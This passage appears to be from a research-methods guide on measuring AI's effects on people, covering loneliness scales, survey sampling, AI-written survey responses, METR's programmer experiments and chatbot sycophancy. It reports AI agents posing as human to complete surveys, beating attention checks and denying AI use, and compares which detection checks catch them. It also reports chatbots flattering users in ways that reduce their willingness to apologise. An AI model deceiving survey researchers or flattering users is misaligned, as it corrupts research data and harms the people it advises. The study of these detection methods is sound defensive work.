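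Even a well-tested scale of people's perceptions measures only those perceptions. Schuff and colleagues built a six-item scale of how predictable an AI system feels and used it in an experiment with 200 people. Explaining the system's answers changed how predictable it felt, but not how often people predicted its answers correctly. Making the system more random made people's predictions worse, but didn't make it feel any less predictable.

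### Borrowing a scale

Fang and colleagues, from OpenAI and MIT, used four existing scales.

| Scale | What it measures | Range | Average at first measurement | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULS-8 | Feeling lonely or isolated | 1–4 | 2.22 | An eight-item version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which has nothing to do with technology |
| LSNS-6 | Contact with family and friends | 0–5 | 3.23 | A scale for finding socially isolated older people |
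| ADS-9, "craving" part | Distress when apart from the chatbot, and a sense of needing it | 1–5 | 1.45 | A scale of dependence on other people, reworded |
| PCUS | Compulsive use that harms daily life | 1–5 | 1.20 | A scale written for ChatGPT users, modelled on measures of behavioural addiction |

Using both ULS-8 and LSNS-6 let the researchers separate feeling lonely from being alone. Neither scale needed rewording, because loneliness and friendship mean the same thing whether or not someone uses a chatbot. The participants were 40 years old on average, younger than the group LSNS-6 was designed for, but this is a smaller change than altering what the questions are about.

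The team made that larger change to the ADS-9, replacing people with a chatbot in its questions. Fang and colleagues describe all four scales as validated, but evidence that a questionnaire detects unhealthy attachment to a partner doesn't show that the reworded version detects unhealthy attachment to software. People can learn how they feel without a partner when the partner leaves or is away for a week. But because participants in the trial had to talk to ChatGPT every day, few of them can have known how they would feel without it.

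The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS) was already about ChatGPT, but its scores were crowded near the bottom of the range. The average was 1.20, which means that most people gave the lowest possible answer to most items. (Fang and colleagues give the top of the range as 5 in most places and as 4 in one, but the average is near the bottom either way.) With scores this low, the scale can't measure much improvement, and a handful of people can account for most of the differences between groups.

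Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, reused the PCUS in a survey of 114 adults and changed it further. They dropped two of its 11 items, one about anxiety when ChatGPT is unavailable and one about failed attempts to cut down, because these overlapped with another scale in the survey. They added an item about becoming fully absorbed in AI, replaced the four answer options with five, and averaged the scores instead of summing them. The revised scale had good internal consistency (alpha = 0.87), but Suh and colleagues warn against comparing its scores with those from the original.

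The changes also affect what a high score means. Withdrawal and loss of control are central to the idea of addiction, whereas people can become absorbed in anything they enjoy. Suh and colleagues' main finding was that people's reasons for using AI predicted problematic use a year later, mainly through how much they used it for emotional purposes. The PCUS itself asks about turning to ChatGPT to relieve anxiety or helplessness, so some of the link may come from asking people nearly the same thing twice.

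Reusing a scale makes sense when it covers the right construct and researchers have tested it on similar people. It saves months of work and allows comparison with earlier results. Mitchell and colleagues list many candidates for studying the long-term effects of AI, including scales of wellbeing, mental effort and personal values. Anyone who changes the subject of the questions or the answer options should repeat at least the factor analysis and the comparison with related scales. Mitchell and colleagues caution that if a model replaces the questionnaire and estimates people's scores from what they write, the estimates are only weak approximations without proper validation and may not carry over to other settings.

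### Writing the questions

A scale can be reliable and still give wrong results if its wording shifts everyone's answers in the same direction. The table shows five common faults.

| Fault | Bad question | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| Leading wording | How much did the chatbot's support help you? | After your last chat, did you feel better, worse or about the same? |
| Agreement bias | Do you agree that the chatbot is like a friend? | Is the chatbot more like a tool or a friend to you, or is it both or neither? |
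| Social desirability | Do you use a chatbot because you have no real friends? | The last time you were upset, who or what did you turn to first? |
| Recall error | How many hours did you spend with chatbots last year? | About how many minutes did you spend with chatbots yesterday? |
| Order effects | How lonely do you feel? (after ten questions about AI addiction) | How lonely do you feel? (at the start of the survey) |

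*Agreement bias* is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that when OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users in November 2024, 10 of the 11 questions were statements to agree or disagree with. If some users agreed out of habit, the survey would overstate how many regard ChatGPT as a friend. Comparing heavy users with other users avoids this problem only if both groups have the habit equally.

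Researchers often guard against agreement bias by wording items so that agreeing raises the score on some and lowers it on others. This works only if each subscale contains both kinds. In the scale by Hegemann and colleagues, all eight items on understanding describe something good about the system, while all five on manifestation describe something bad. The two groups found by factor analysis may therefore partly reflect how people respond to positive and negative statements. The manifestation group originally had one positive item, about being able to influence the system's decisions, but the researchers dropped it because it fitted poorly in the second sample. Repeating the analysis with positive and negative items in both subscales would show whether the wording affected the grouping.

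*Social desirability* is the wish to look good. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 150 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. At the end, they asked participants whether they had used AI to help with their answers, and promised that saying so would not affect payment. Nobody said yes, but copy-and-paste records suggested that 4 of the 50 people who took the standard version of the survey had used AI.

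Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, reports that 34.3% of people in another Prolific sample, from 2024, said they used AI to answer open-ended survey questions. Both samples came from the same website, so the wording probably explains much of the gap between that figure and Xu and Malkin's zero. The 2024 researchers asked about people's habits across all the surveys they had taken, while Xu and Malkin asked people to admit something they might have done minutes earlier to the researchers who were paying them.

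Faulty memory can distort even honest answers. The last question in OpenAI's survey was about how using ChatGPT had changed people's desire to interact with others. To answer it, people must remember how sociable they used to be, compare that with the present and then work out how much of the difference is due to ChatGPT. People can more easily report how much time they spent with friends this week, and a researcher can repeat that question a month later and calculate the change. Fang and colleagues did something similar by measuring outcomes every week.

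Earlier questions can also affect later answers. Suh and colleagues asked about AI dependence and problematic use before they asked about loneliness, so people may have had their chatbot in mind when rating how lonely they felt. Hegemann and colleagues put their four scales in random order for each person. One scale can still affect the next, but random ordering spreads the influence evenly and lets researchers check whether the order made a difference.

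A few *cognitive interviews* will catch many faults before a survey goes out. The interviewer asks people what they think each question means and how they arrived at their answer. Schuff and colleagues used such interviews, along with expert reviews, to cut 60 draft items to six.

### Choosing whom to ask

In a *probability sample*, every member of a population has a known chance of selection. A researcher might draw home addresses at random, or a company might draw user accounts. Members of an *opt-in panel*, such as Prolific or Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), sign up and choose which paid surveys to fill in. Opt-in panels are much cheaper and faster, and many studies in this field rely on them.

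A survey panel can match the population demographically and still differ from it in the behaviour being measured. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 3,242 Americans about their use of AI and trust in it. The sample came from Prolific and roughly matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. But everyone in it did paid tasks online, and such people probably use AI more than other Americans of the same age. Any estimate of how many Americans use AI would need a probability sample, or at least a check against one.

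The choice of panel can matter more than anything in the questionnaire. Xu and Malkin gave the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on MTurk, all in the US and with approval ratings above 98%. They suspected 8% of the Prolific participants and 83.7% of the MTurk participants of using AI to write answers. Since both groups got the same questions, the gap must come from who was answering. Four in ten MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together. Across both platforms, suspected AI users were also significantly more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms, so a researcher who used only MTurk could have wrongly concluded that the public has little objection to this.

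A company can draw a better sample than a panel provides because it has a list of its users. OpenAI invited two groups to its survey: a random selection of people who used ChatGPT's voice feature, and "power users" who had been among the top 1,000 voice users on at least one day. The invitation appeared on the ChatGPT website, so people who used ChatGPT only on their phones never saw it, even though the voice feature had at first worked only on phones. Users who saw the invitation could also ignore it.

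*Non-response* can bias a survey even when the people invited were selected at random. Suppose 1,000 users see a pop-up, 100 of them answer, and 20 of those report signs of dependence. That is 20% of those who answered, but the share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 2%, if nobody else would have reported signs, to 92%, if everybody else would have. The true share is unlikely to be at either extreme, but more answers from the same kind of volunteer won't narrow the range much. Researchers could narrow it more by following up with a random selection of the people who ignored the pop-up and paying them to answer.

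*Weighting* corrects for groups that are too large or too small in the sample. Of the 4,076 replies to OpenAI's survey, 1,743 (43%) came from power users. Phang and colleagues reported the two groups separately, which avoids the problem. To get one figure for everybody, they would have had to weight the answers. Suppose that heavy users make up 5% of all users, and that 20% of heavy users and 8% of the rest call the chatbot a friend. Simply pooling the replies gives:

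0.43 × 20% + 0.57 × 8% ≈ 13%

Weighting each group by its share of all users gives:

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 8% = 8.6%

Each heavy user's answer gets a weight of 0.05 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 0.12, and everyone else's gets 0.95 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 1.67. These unequal weights make the 4,076 replies only about as precise as 2,600 from a simple random sample. Weighting also can't correct for differences the researchers don't know about. If lonely heavy users are more likely to answer than contented ones, giving all heavy users the same smaller weight still leaves lonely people overrepresented among them.

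Researchers also have to decide whether a percentage should describe users or the public. If 30% of adults use a chatbot and 10% of those users rely on it for comfort, then 3% of all adults rely on it for comfort, and a headline could truthfully give either figure. The trial by Fang and colleagues recruited participants from an opt-in panel. About half already used ChatGPT in text form at least a few times a week, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot such as Replika. The participants therefore represented neither the public nor companion-app users, and their average scores are a poor guide to how dependent Replika's users are.

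### Answers written by language models

Simple bots have filled in online surveys for decades, but language models can give much more convincing answers. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that takes online surveys. It plays a person of a given age, income and education, and remembers its earlier answers to avoid contradicting itself. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, the standard questions for catching careless respondents and simple bots. Cronbach's alpha doesn't protect against such agents either, because although random clicking lowers it, an agent that answers consistently can raise it.

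Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood conflates three cases: a person getting a chatbot's help with some answers, a person giving an agent the link to a survey, and an agent maintaining its own panel account for months while the platform checks its device and history. They say that Westwood tested only the second. They are right that passing one survey is much easier than going undetected in a panel for months. But the distinction is less reassuring if real panel members, with real histories, send agents in their place. One of the five authors works at Prolific, which has an interest in the matter, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply.

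Estimates of how often AI agents take surveys vary widely. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) ran the same checks on samples from 13 companies. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the checks flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the companies and about 16% of 400 responses from the other, MTurk. The MTurk responses were so poor that Gordon thinks they came from old-fashioned scripted bots. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detector, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the detector.

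In the researchers' own test, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. With only 124 people, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 2.4%, so the few responses it flagged outside MTurk might all have come from humans. The detector might also miss agents designed to evade it, since four of the five agents tested were ordinary commercial products.

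Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. Across seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed their AI tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. False alarms therefore can't explain the whole gap between the studies. If the tests catch every agent, even a 6% failure rate implies that nearly 4% of participants were agents. The remaining difference may come from the choice of platforms or what each test counts as AI. Gordon's team also used only people with high approval ratings.

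People may still be a bigger problem for online surveys than AI agents. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that psychologist Leib Litman investigated suspicious responses and found that apparent bots were often people abroad who knew little English and filled in surveys for money. A chatbot would make such people harder to spot by helping them write fluent answers.

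### Which defences work

In early 2026, Rilla and colleagues told nine AI agents to pose as human and had each take their survey 40 times. No single check reliably caught them all. Google's reCAPTCHA flagged two commercial agents every time but rarely flagged those built from free, downloadable models. Recording whether respondents pasted text caught two other commercial agents every time and none of the free ones. Instructions on the page that people can't see tricked all the free agents in one version and none in two others. Cloudflare, a widely used service for blocking bots, caught none of the agents.

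On average, every agent differed from people far more in its written answers than in its timing or ratings. These averages don't show how often a researcher would be right about one respondent. Rilla and colleagues also didn't try to train the agents to write like survey participants, as a determined fraudster might. Cost will not stop fraudsters, because the human participants earned £0.75 each, while the free agents cost only electricity to run for someone with a suitable computer, and one commercial agent cost about five US cents per survey.

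To detect participants who use chatbots to help with their answers, Xu and Malkin recommend recording when people copy and paste. They flagged anyone who copied text from the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every open question. Simple open questions also helped. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, compared with 1 of the other 153 participants. When asked the shape of a red ball, most suspected AI users wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while most others wrote "round" or "circle".

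Preventing participants from pasting any text worked badly on MTurk. Suspected AI use fell but stayed above 27.5%, and 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation. A gentler approach is to ask people not to use AI. When this was tried on Prolific, suspected use fell from 4 people in 50 to none, although a difference that small could easily be chance.

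The same request had a clearer effect on agents. Anthropic's Claude agent completed about half the surveys without the request and refused all 30 that included it. Perplexity's agent still completed 7 of 30, but each time it selected an option saying it could not guarantee that it wouldn't use AI. Google's Gemini agent refused every survey, with or without the request. When the Claude and Perplexity agents finished a survey, they nearly always admitted to being AI if asked. But when Rilla and colleagues told agents to identify as human, only one of the nine regularly admitted to using AI. A request and a direct question are worth including because they take almost no effort to add, but they will mostly stop people who weren't trying very hard to cheat.

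*The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) suggests recruiting in two stages. Researchers give many people a short study and invite only those who answer it well to take the main one. Platforms can help by checking identities more strictly. Both measures make fraud harder, but they can also skew the sample, because people who write carefully and don't mind showing identification may differ from other chatbot users. Someone in distress, for example, may not write carefully.

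Removing participants flagged as likely to have answered with AI creates a particular problem in surveys about AI. Someone who can't answer a five-minute questionnaire without a chatbot may be the kind of user a study of dependence needs to find. Deleting every flagged response may therefore make the estimate of dependence too low, but if researchers keep them all, some answers will describe a user made up by a language model. Researchers can reduce the problem by reporting results with and without the flagged responses and interviewing some of the flagged participants by video.

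## Measuring what people do as well as what they say

People can answer a well-written survey carefully and honestly and still be wrong about how AI has affected them. To say how much time a chatbot saved them this afternoon, they have to guess how long the work would have taken without it, and how hard the work felt can bias that guess.

Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment by Deslauriers and colleagues in which students in active classes learned more than students in lectures but felt they had learned less. The students in active classes seem to have mistaken the extra effort for a sign that they weren't learning. When software does part of the work and the task feels easy, people could make the opposite mistake and think they have learned more than they have.

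Researchers can record what people do instead of relying on such guesses. They can time people at a task, test them later without AI, follow decisions that have real consequences, or count how often people accept wrong advice.

### Programmers who felt faster

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known comparison of felt and measured effects. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real jobs from their project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each job. Because the programmers defined the jobs beforehand, they could not appear more productive by splitting one job into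 several.

The participants completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average. They logged their own time and usually recorded their screens. Before starting, they expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. But jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. For a job that takes an hour without AI, a 20% cut would mean 48 minutes with it, while the measured slowdown means about 71.

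The programmers were otherwise fairly good at predicting how long jobs would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged AI's effect on those times. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. Some said the work took less effort with AI, which might explain why it felt quicker, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that people were trading speed for ease.

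The programmers' estimates help predict whether they will keep using AI, while the timings show whether they finish jobs sooner with it. A programmer might reasonably choose a tool that takes longer but is less tiring. But a manager who used the programmers' estimates to set deadlines would miss those deadlines.

### When people won't work without AI

The slowdown is out of date as a measure of how AI affects programmers' speed. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten programmers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). These are METR's latest estimates comparing work with and without AI, but METR considers them unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved.

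The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. One participant compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Some programmers declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were withholding tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI.

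Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, seven would take 9 hours and three would take 2 hours, saving 31 of the 100 hours, or 31%. But if the programmer leaves those three jobs out of the experiment, the researchers would measure a saving of 7 hours in 70, or 10%. Randomly choosing which of the remaining jobs are done with AI doesn't correct this, because the jobs with the largest savings are still missing.

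Timing had also become harder. Some programmers did one job while an AI agent worked on another, so they struggled to say how long either had taken. Some were also less likely to finish jobs they had to do without AI, and one person finished none of those jobs.

METR has since tried giving everybody AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, randomly assigned people to use either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, but that also means the pilot can't show how much faster people are with AI than without it.

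AI probably speeds up experienced programmers now, but METR has no reliable estimate of how much. The 2025 experiment is still good evidence that people can use a tool for many hours and be wrong about whether it saves time.

### Medical decisions

In their experiment, Bean and colleagues measured behaviour by the answers people gave after consulting a model. Participants had to name possible conditions and decide what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. On both tasks, the models' own scores were poor predictors of how well people would do with their help.

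A review of 19 studies, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), found that language models alone made the right decision about seeking care 57.8% to 76.0% of the time, compared with 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople alone. Neither range measures how well people decide with a model's help. In interviews for *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), people tended to use technology to gather and analyse information, then put it together and made the final decision themselves, so they could still decide wrongly after a correct suggestion.

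*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health app. Some used a chatbot with minimal instructions, and others used one of two versions designed to prepare them for a doctor's appointment. People who used the specialised versions were more likely to say that they felt prepared, knew what they wanted to ask and wished to use the tool again. But they answered straight after the chat, so their answers can't show whether the appointment went better.

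*Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment that used hospital records to study how chatbots affect medical care. A large public hospital in China's Sichuan province sent patients a message encouraging them to consult a chatbot before their visit, and the researchers linked use of the chatbot to each patient's diagnoses, prescriptions and tests. They were concerned that AI training makes chatbots cautious about medication, so patients might arrive with advice that favours tests over drugs. A patient could be pleased with the visit without realising that the chatbot had changed the treatment. The records would show such a change, although a doctor would still have to judge whether it was good.

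### How often people accept wrong advice

*Reliance* is how far people act on a system's advice. Researchers usually measure it by having people answer a question, showing them the advice and letting them change their answer. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, 410 people answered general knowledge questions this way. When the advice conflicted with their first answer, they switched 58% of the time. Overall, they changed roughly 22% of their answers, but their accuracy barely moved, from 62.7% to 63.1%, because the advice was wrong about as often as they were.

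A switching rate is therefore not enough. Suppose two people each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and a chatbot disagrees with every answer and is right on 50 of the questions.

| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Switches in total | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Second person | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50 | 50 |

Both people switch half the time, but only the first benefits. To tell them apart, researchers must know which advice is wrong, so they often plant the errors themselves. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study whose participants were mostly nurses, did this with 21 fictional patients. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it, so the researchers could compare their decisions with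 their ratings.

How much people say they trust an AI system does not always predict how much they rely on it. In the general knowledge quiz, people who said they trusted the model more on the task took its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.58. But in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, most of the physicians gave more doses to patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to a drug. They did so whatever they thought of AI in general or of this system's reliability. If a hospital had surveyed its doctors and trained only those most favorable to AI to be careful, it would have left most of the problem unaddressed.

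Recognising bad advice doesn't guarantee that people will reject it, either. Participants in *But it sounded confident* often noticed when a chatbot's medical advice was wrong, and trusted it less. Yet their willingness to follow advice didn't always match what they thought of it, and disclaimers didn't reliably make them want a second opinion.

### Learning with AI and being tested without it

A student's score while using AI shows what the student and the AI can do together, so researchers have to test the student without AI to find out what the student has learned.

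*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) measured the maths performance of nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Some students practised with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, some with a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, and others with only their books and notes. They then took a test without AI. During practice, the chat group scored 48% higher than the group without AI, and the tutor group scored 127% higher. On the test, the chat group scored 17% lower than the group that had practised without AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as that group.

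If students without AI had averaged 40 out of 100 in both practice and the test, the chat group would have averaged about 59 in practice and 33 on the test. The tutor group would have averaged about 91 in practice and 40 on the test. A school that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that both versions worked very well.

Students with the chat version did not notice that they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better on the test than they had. Their opinions may still help predict whether they will choose to practise with AI at home. The test shows whether that practice is likely to help, at least in the short run. Students took it in the same session as the practice, so it can't show what they would remember by the end of term.

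Confidence was no better a guide to performance in *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a small randomised trial in which teams handled simulated emergencies. Students became more confident whether or not they had a language model, and those who had one were neither faster nor more accurate. In 3 of the 18 scenarios, every team with the model chose a wrong answer, while results varied among the other teams. Teams that consult the same model can all make the same mistake, and an average score would not show this.

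### Flattery that people rate highly

The quality people like in sycophantic replies may be what harms them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or critical chatbot over eight turns.

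People who got flattering replies rated them 9% to 15% higher in quality. After the live chats, they were 13% more inclined to return to the chatbot with similar questions, but 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, a drop of about half a point on a seven-point scale. In the imagined disputes, that willingness dropped by 21% to 28%.

The quality ratings show whether people like the advice and might come back for more. Willingness to make amends is closer to what the advice does to their relationships, but it is self-reported, and people often intend to apologise and then don't. Cheng and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour by having people in the imagined disputes write to the other person. After flattering replies, 50% of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 75% after critical replies. But writing to an imaginary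 friend has no real consequences. A stronger test would be to contact the people with real conflicts a few weeks later and ask whether they had apologised.

The experiments also had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic than they would have been without advice. More apology isn't always better. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explained in an earlier version of the paper that the real conflicts were deliberately ambiguous and fairly low in stakes, so some participants may have had little to apologise for. The evidence of harm is clearer in the imagined disputes, where outsiders had agreed who was at fault.

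In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed human more and rated the reply higher, but the label did not detectably change how much flattery affected their judgement. Telling users that they are talking to an AI may therefore lower the trust they report without protecting them from flattery. Many participants also described the flattering chatbots as "objective" or "fair", so asking users whether a chatbot is biased in their favour is unlikely to reveal flattery.

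### When behaviour misleads

A precise record of behaviour can still measure the wrong thing. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which programmers built a very basic web server 56% faster with AI. Many such servers are probably in the models' training data, and building one requires no knowledge of an existing project. The result may be right for that task, but it is weak evidence of how much AI would help programmers fix a fault in a million lines of code that they helped to write.

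Counts of output are just as risky. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers with AI wrote 47% more code for each hour they had expected a job to take, even though the jobs took longer than those done without AI. A company that counted lines of code would have concluded that AI was making its programmers more productive.

Speed is a better measure, but people's speed can increase more than the value of their work. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of their work's value were only 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI, depending on how the question was worded. METR thinks people use AI for tasks that would otherwise not be worth doing, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that a simple chart would have covered, and saving time on these tasks adds little value.

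Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the work of two of them and is confident that both exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 experiment, though they may have overcorrected. The survey also asked how much pay people would give up to keep AI for a month, and the median answer was 29% of salary. Nobody actually had to give up pay, so METR suggests repeating the question with a real chance of losing access.

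People may also behave differently because they are in a study. Some of METR's programmers said they had used AI more than usual because of the experiment, although the slowdown was similar among those who used it normally. Someone who knows that a researcher is counting mistakes may check a chatbot's advice more carefully than they otherwise would. Records that an organisation keeps anyway, such as prescriptions, are less affected by this problem. Researchers can also let people get used to the set-up before they start measuring.

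Participants don't always follow the rules, either. Of the 54 screen recordings that METR checked for cheating, three showed programmers using AI when they weren't supposed to. If many people in a control group did this, the two groups would become more alike and AI's effect would look smaller than it is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends monitoring for this and keeping the same version of the model throughout a study. It also recommends stating which people, tasks, settings and systems the findings cover, because a result for one combination may not hold for another.

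### Pairing the two kinds of measure

1. Write down the decision that the study should inform, and what each measure will contribute. For a maths tutor, ratings might help to predict whether students will use it, and test scores whether they should.
2. Make the measures comparable. If the behavioural measure is minutes spent on a task, ask people to estimate the minutes, and don't ask whether AI made them "more productive".
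3. Ask people what they expect before they start and what they think happened afterwards. Do this before they see any results.
4. Record what they do with and without AI, and let chance decide who gets it, or for which tasks, where possible. If learning matters, test people without AI, ideally again some weeks later. If reliance matters, include advice that is known to be wrong.
5. Keep a record of everyone who declines or drops out, and of the tasks people hold back. Ask them why.
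6. Compare the averages, and then check whether the people who report the largest gains actually made them.
7. If the measures disagree, look for faults in both before concluding that people have misjudged themselves.

The table gives some common disagreements.

| Disagreement | Possible explanations | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| People feel faster but take longer | The work feels easier, or they are doing it more thoroughly | Ratings of effort, and quality scores from reviewers who don't know who used AI |
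| People feel they have learned more but score lower without AI | The AI did the thinking, or the test covered something else | A second test, matched to what they practised |
| People say they distrust the AI but follow it | It influences them without their noticing, or they can tell when it is right | Acceptance of right and wrong advice, counted separately |
| People feel no benefit but do better | They mistake effort for failure, or the gain is too small to notice | Whether they change their minds when they see their results |

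Suppose students who use an AI maths tutor rate their progress at 7 out of 10, and students who use a textbook rate theirs at 6. On a test without AI, the tutor group averages 55 marks and the textbook group 62. The researchers first confirm that the test covers what both groups practised, then compare ratings with marks within the tutor group. If the students who gave the highest ratings got the lowest marks, they may be mistaking easy practice for learning, and a short quiz without AI after each session would let them see what they can do alone. If the students who gave the highest ratings also got the highest marks, the ratings reflect who learned most within the group, but the students haven't recognised that they would have learned more from the textbook. Similarly, the programmers in METR's study could tell which jobs would take longest but didn't recognise that AI was slowing them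 down.

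## Randomised experiments with AI users

Someone who feels lonelier after a month of using a chatbot can't tell whether the chatbot is to blame, because they don't know how they would have felt without it. Researchers can answer the question for groups of people with a randomised experiment, provided they treat the groups the same apart from chatbot use.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 Americans to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random. All of them had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 SD and reported more contact with people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after the ban ended. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes, or colleagues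 for ideas, instead of an AI. The credibility of the result depends on several design choices.

### What the comparison group does

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes a week-long experiment in which people who talked to a companion chatbot became less lonely. The control group also became less lonely, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring. Without a control group, the experiment would have overstated the chatbot's effect.

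The control group can go without AI, use the same software with the AI switched off, use a different tool or carry on as normal. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers justify their choice, because it can determine the result. In earlier research cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, an AI companion relieved loneliness more than YouTube or a journal did, and about as much as a stranger did. But the UBC students gained more from texting a fellow student than from texting the chatbot. They had briefly met that student face to face, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, so a fairer comparison might have given a different result.

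Telling a control group to carry on as normal is increasingly awkward because its members may already use AI. In the five-week *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), one group talked to a chatbot about their feelings and relationships for ten minutes a day, while the other used AI and the internet as usual. If people in the second group already confided in a chatbot, the study compared heavier use with lighter use rather than with no use.

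Taking AI away, as Zhao and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but it measures what happens when habitual users stop, which may not be the reverse of what happened when they started. Participants also had to be willing to go without AI for $40 a week. As with METR's programmers, the people who would refuse may be those whose lives would change most without it.

### Dose and duration

Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial by Fang and colleagues used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day over 28 days, or about two and a half hours in total. Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT ran to more than a million words in three weeks. A trial of five minutes a day can't show how use that heavy affects someone, and no ethics board should let researchers assign people to it. But researchers could safely assign some people to five minutes a day and others to thirty, and test whether the longer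 conversations make a difference.

A short trial can miss effects that build up and overstate effects that wear off. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the difference between the groups in time spent socialising grew over the two weeks, so a three-day ban might have shown no effect. Researchers can catch these changes by measuring people before the trial, several times during it and again some weeks after it ends.

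### Outcomes fixed in advance

In a *preregistration*, researchers publish a dated plan before they see any results. The plan states what they predict, which outcome matters most and how they will analyse the data. Without one, a team could measure a dozen outcomes and report only the two that showed an effect. The guidelines call for naming a single main outcome and stating the smallest effect on it that would matter in practice.

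Preregistration also exposes failed predictions that researchers could otherwise quietly drop. Guingrich and Graziano registered seven predictions for their 21-day trial of Replika, and three failed outright, including the prediction that lonelier people would see the chatbot as more human-like.

Researchers may still have good reasons to depart from the plan. Zhao and colleagues had planned to compare people's scores at the start and end of the two weeks, but their main analysis also used the surveys in between. They disclosed the change and reported that an analysis closer to the plan gave similar estimates.

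### Participants who break the rules

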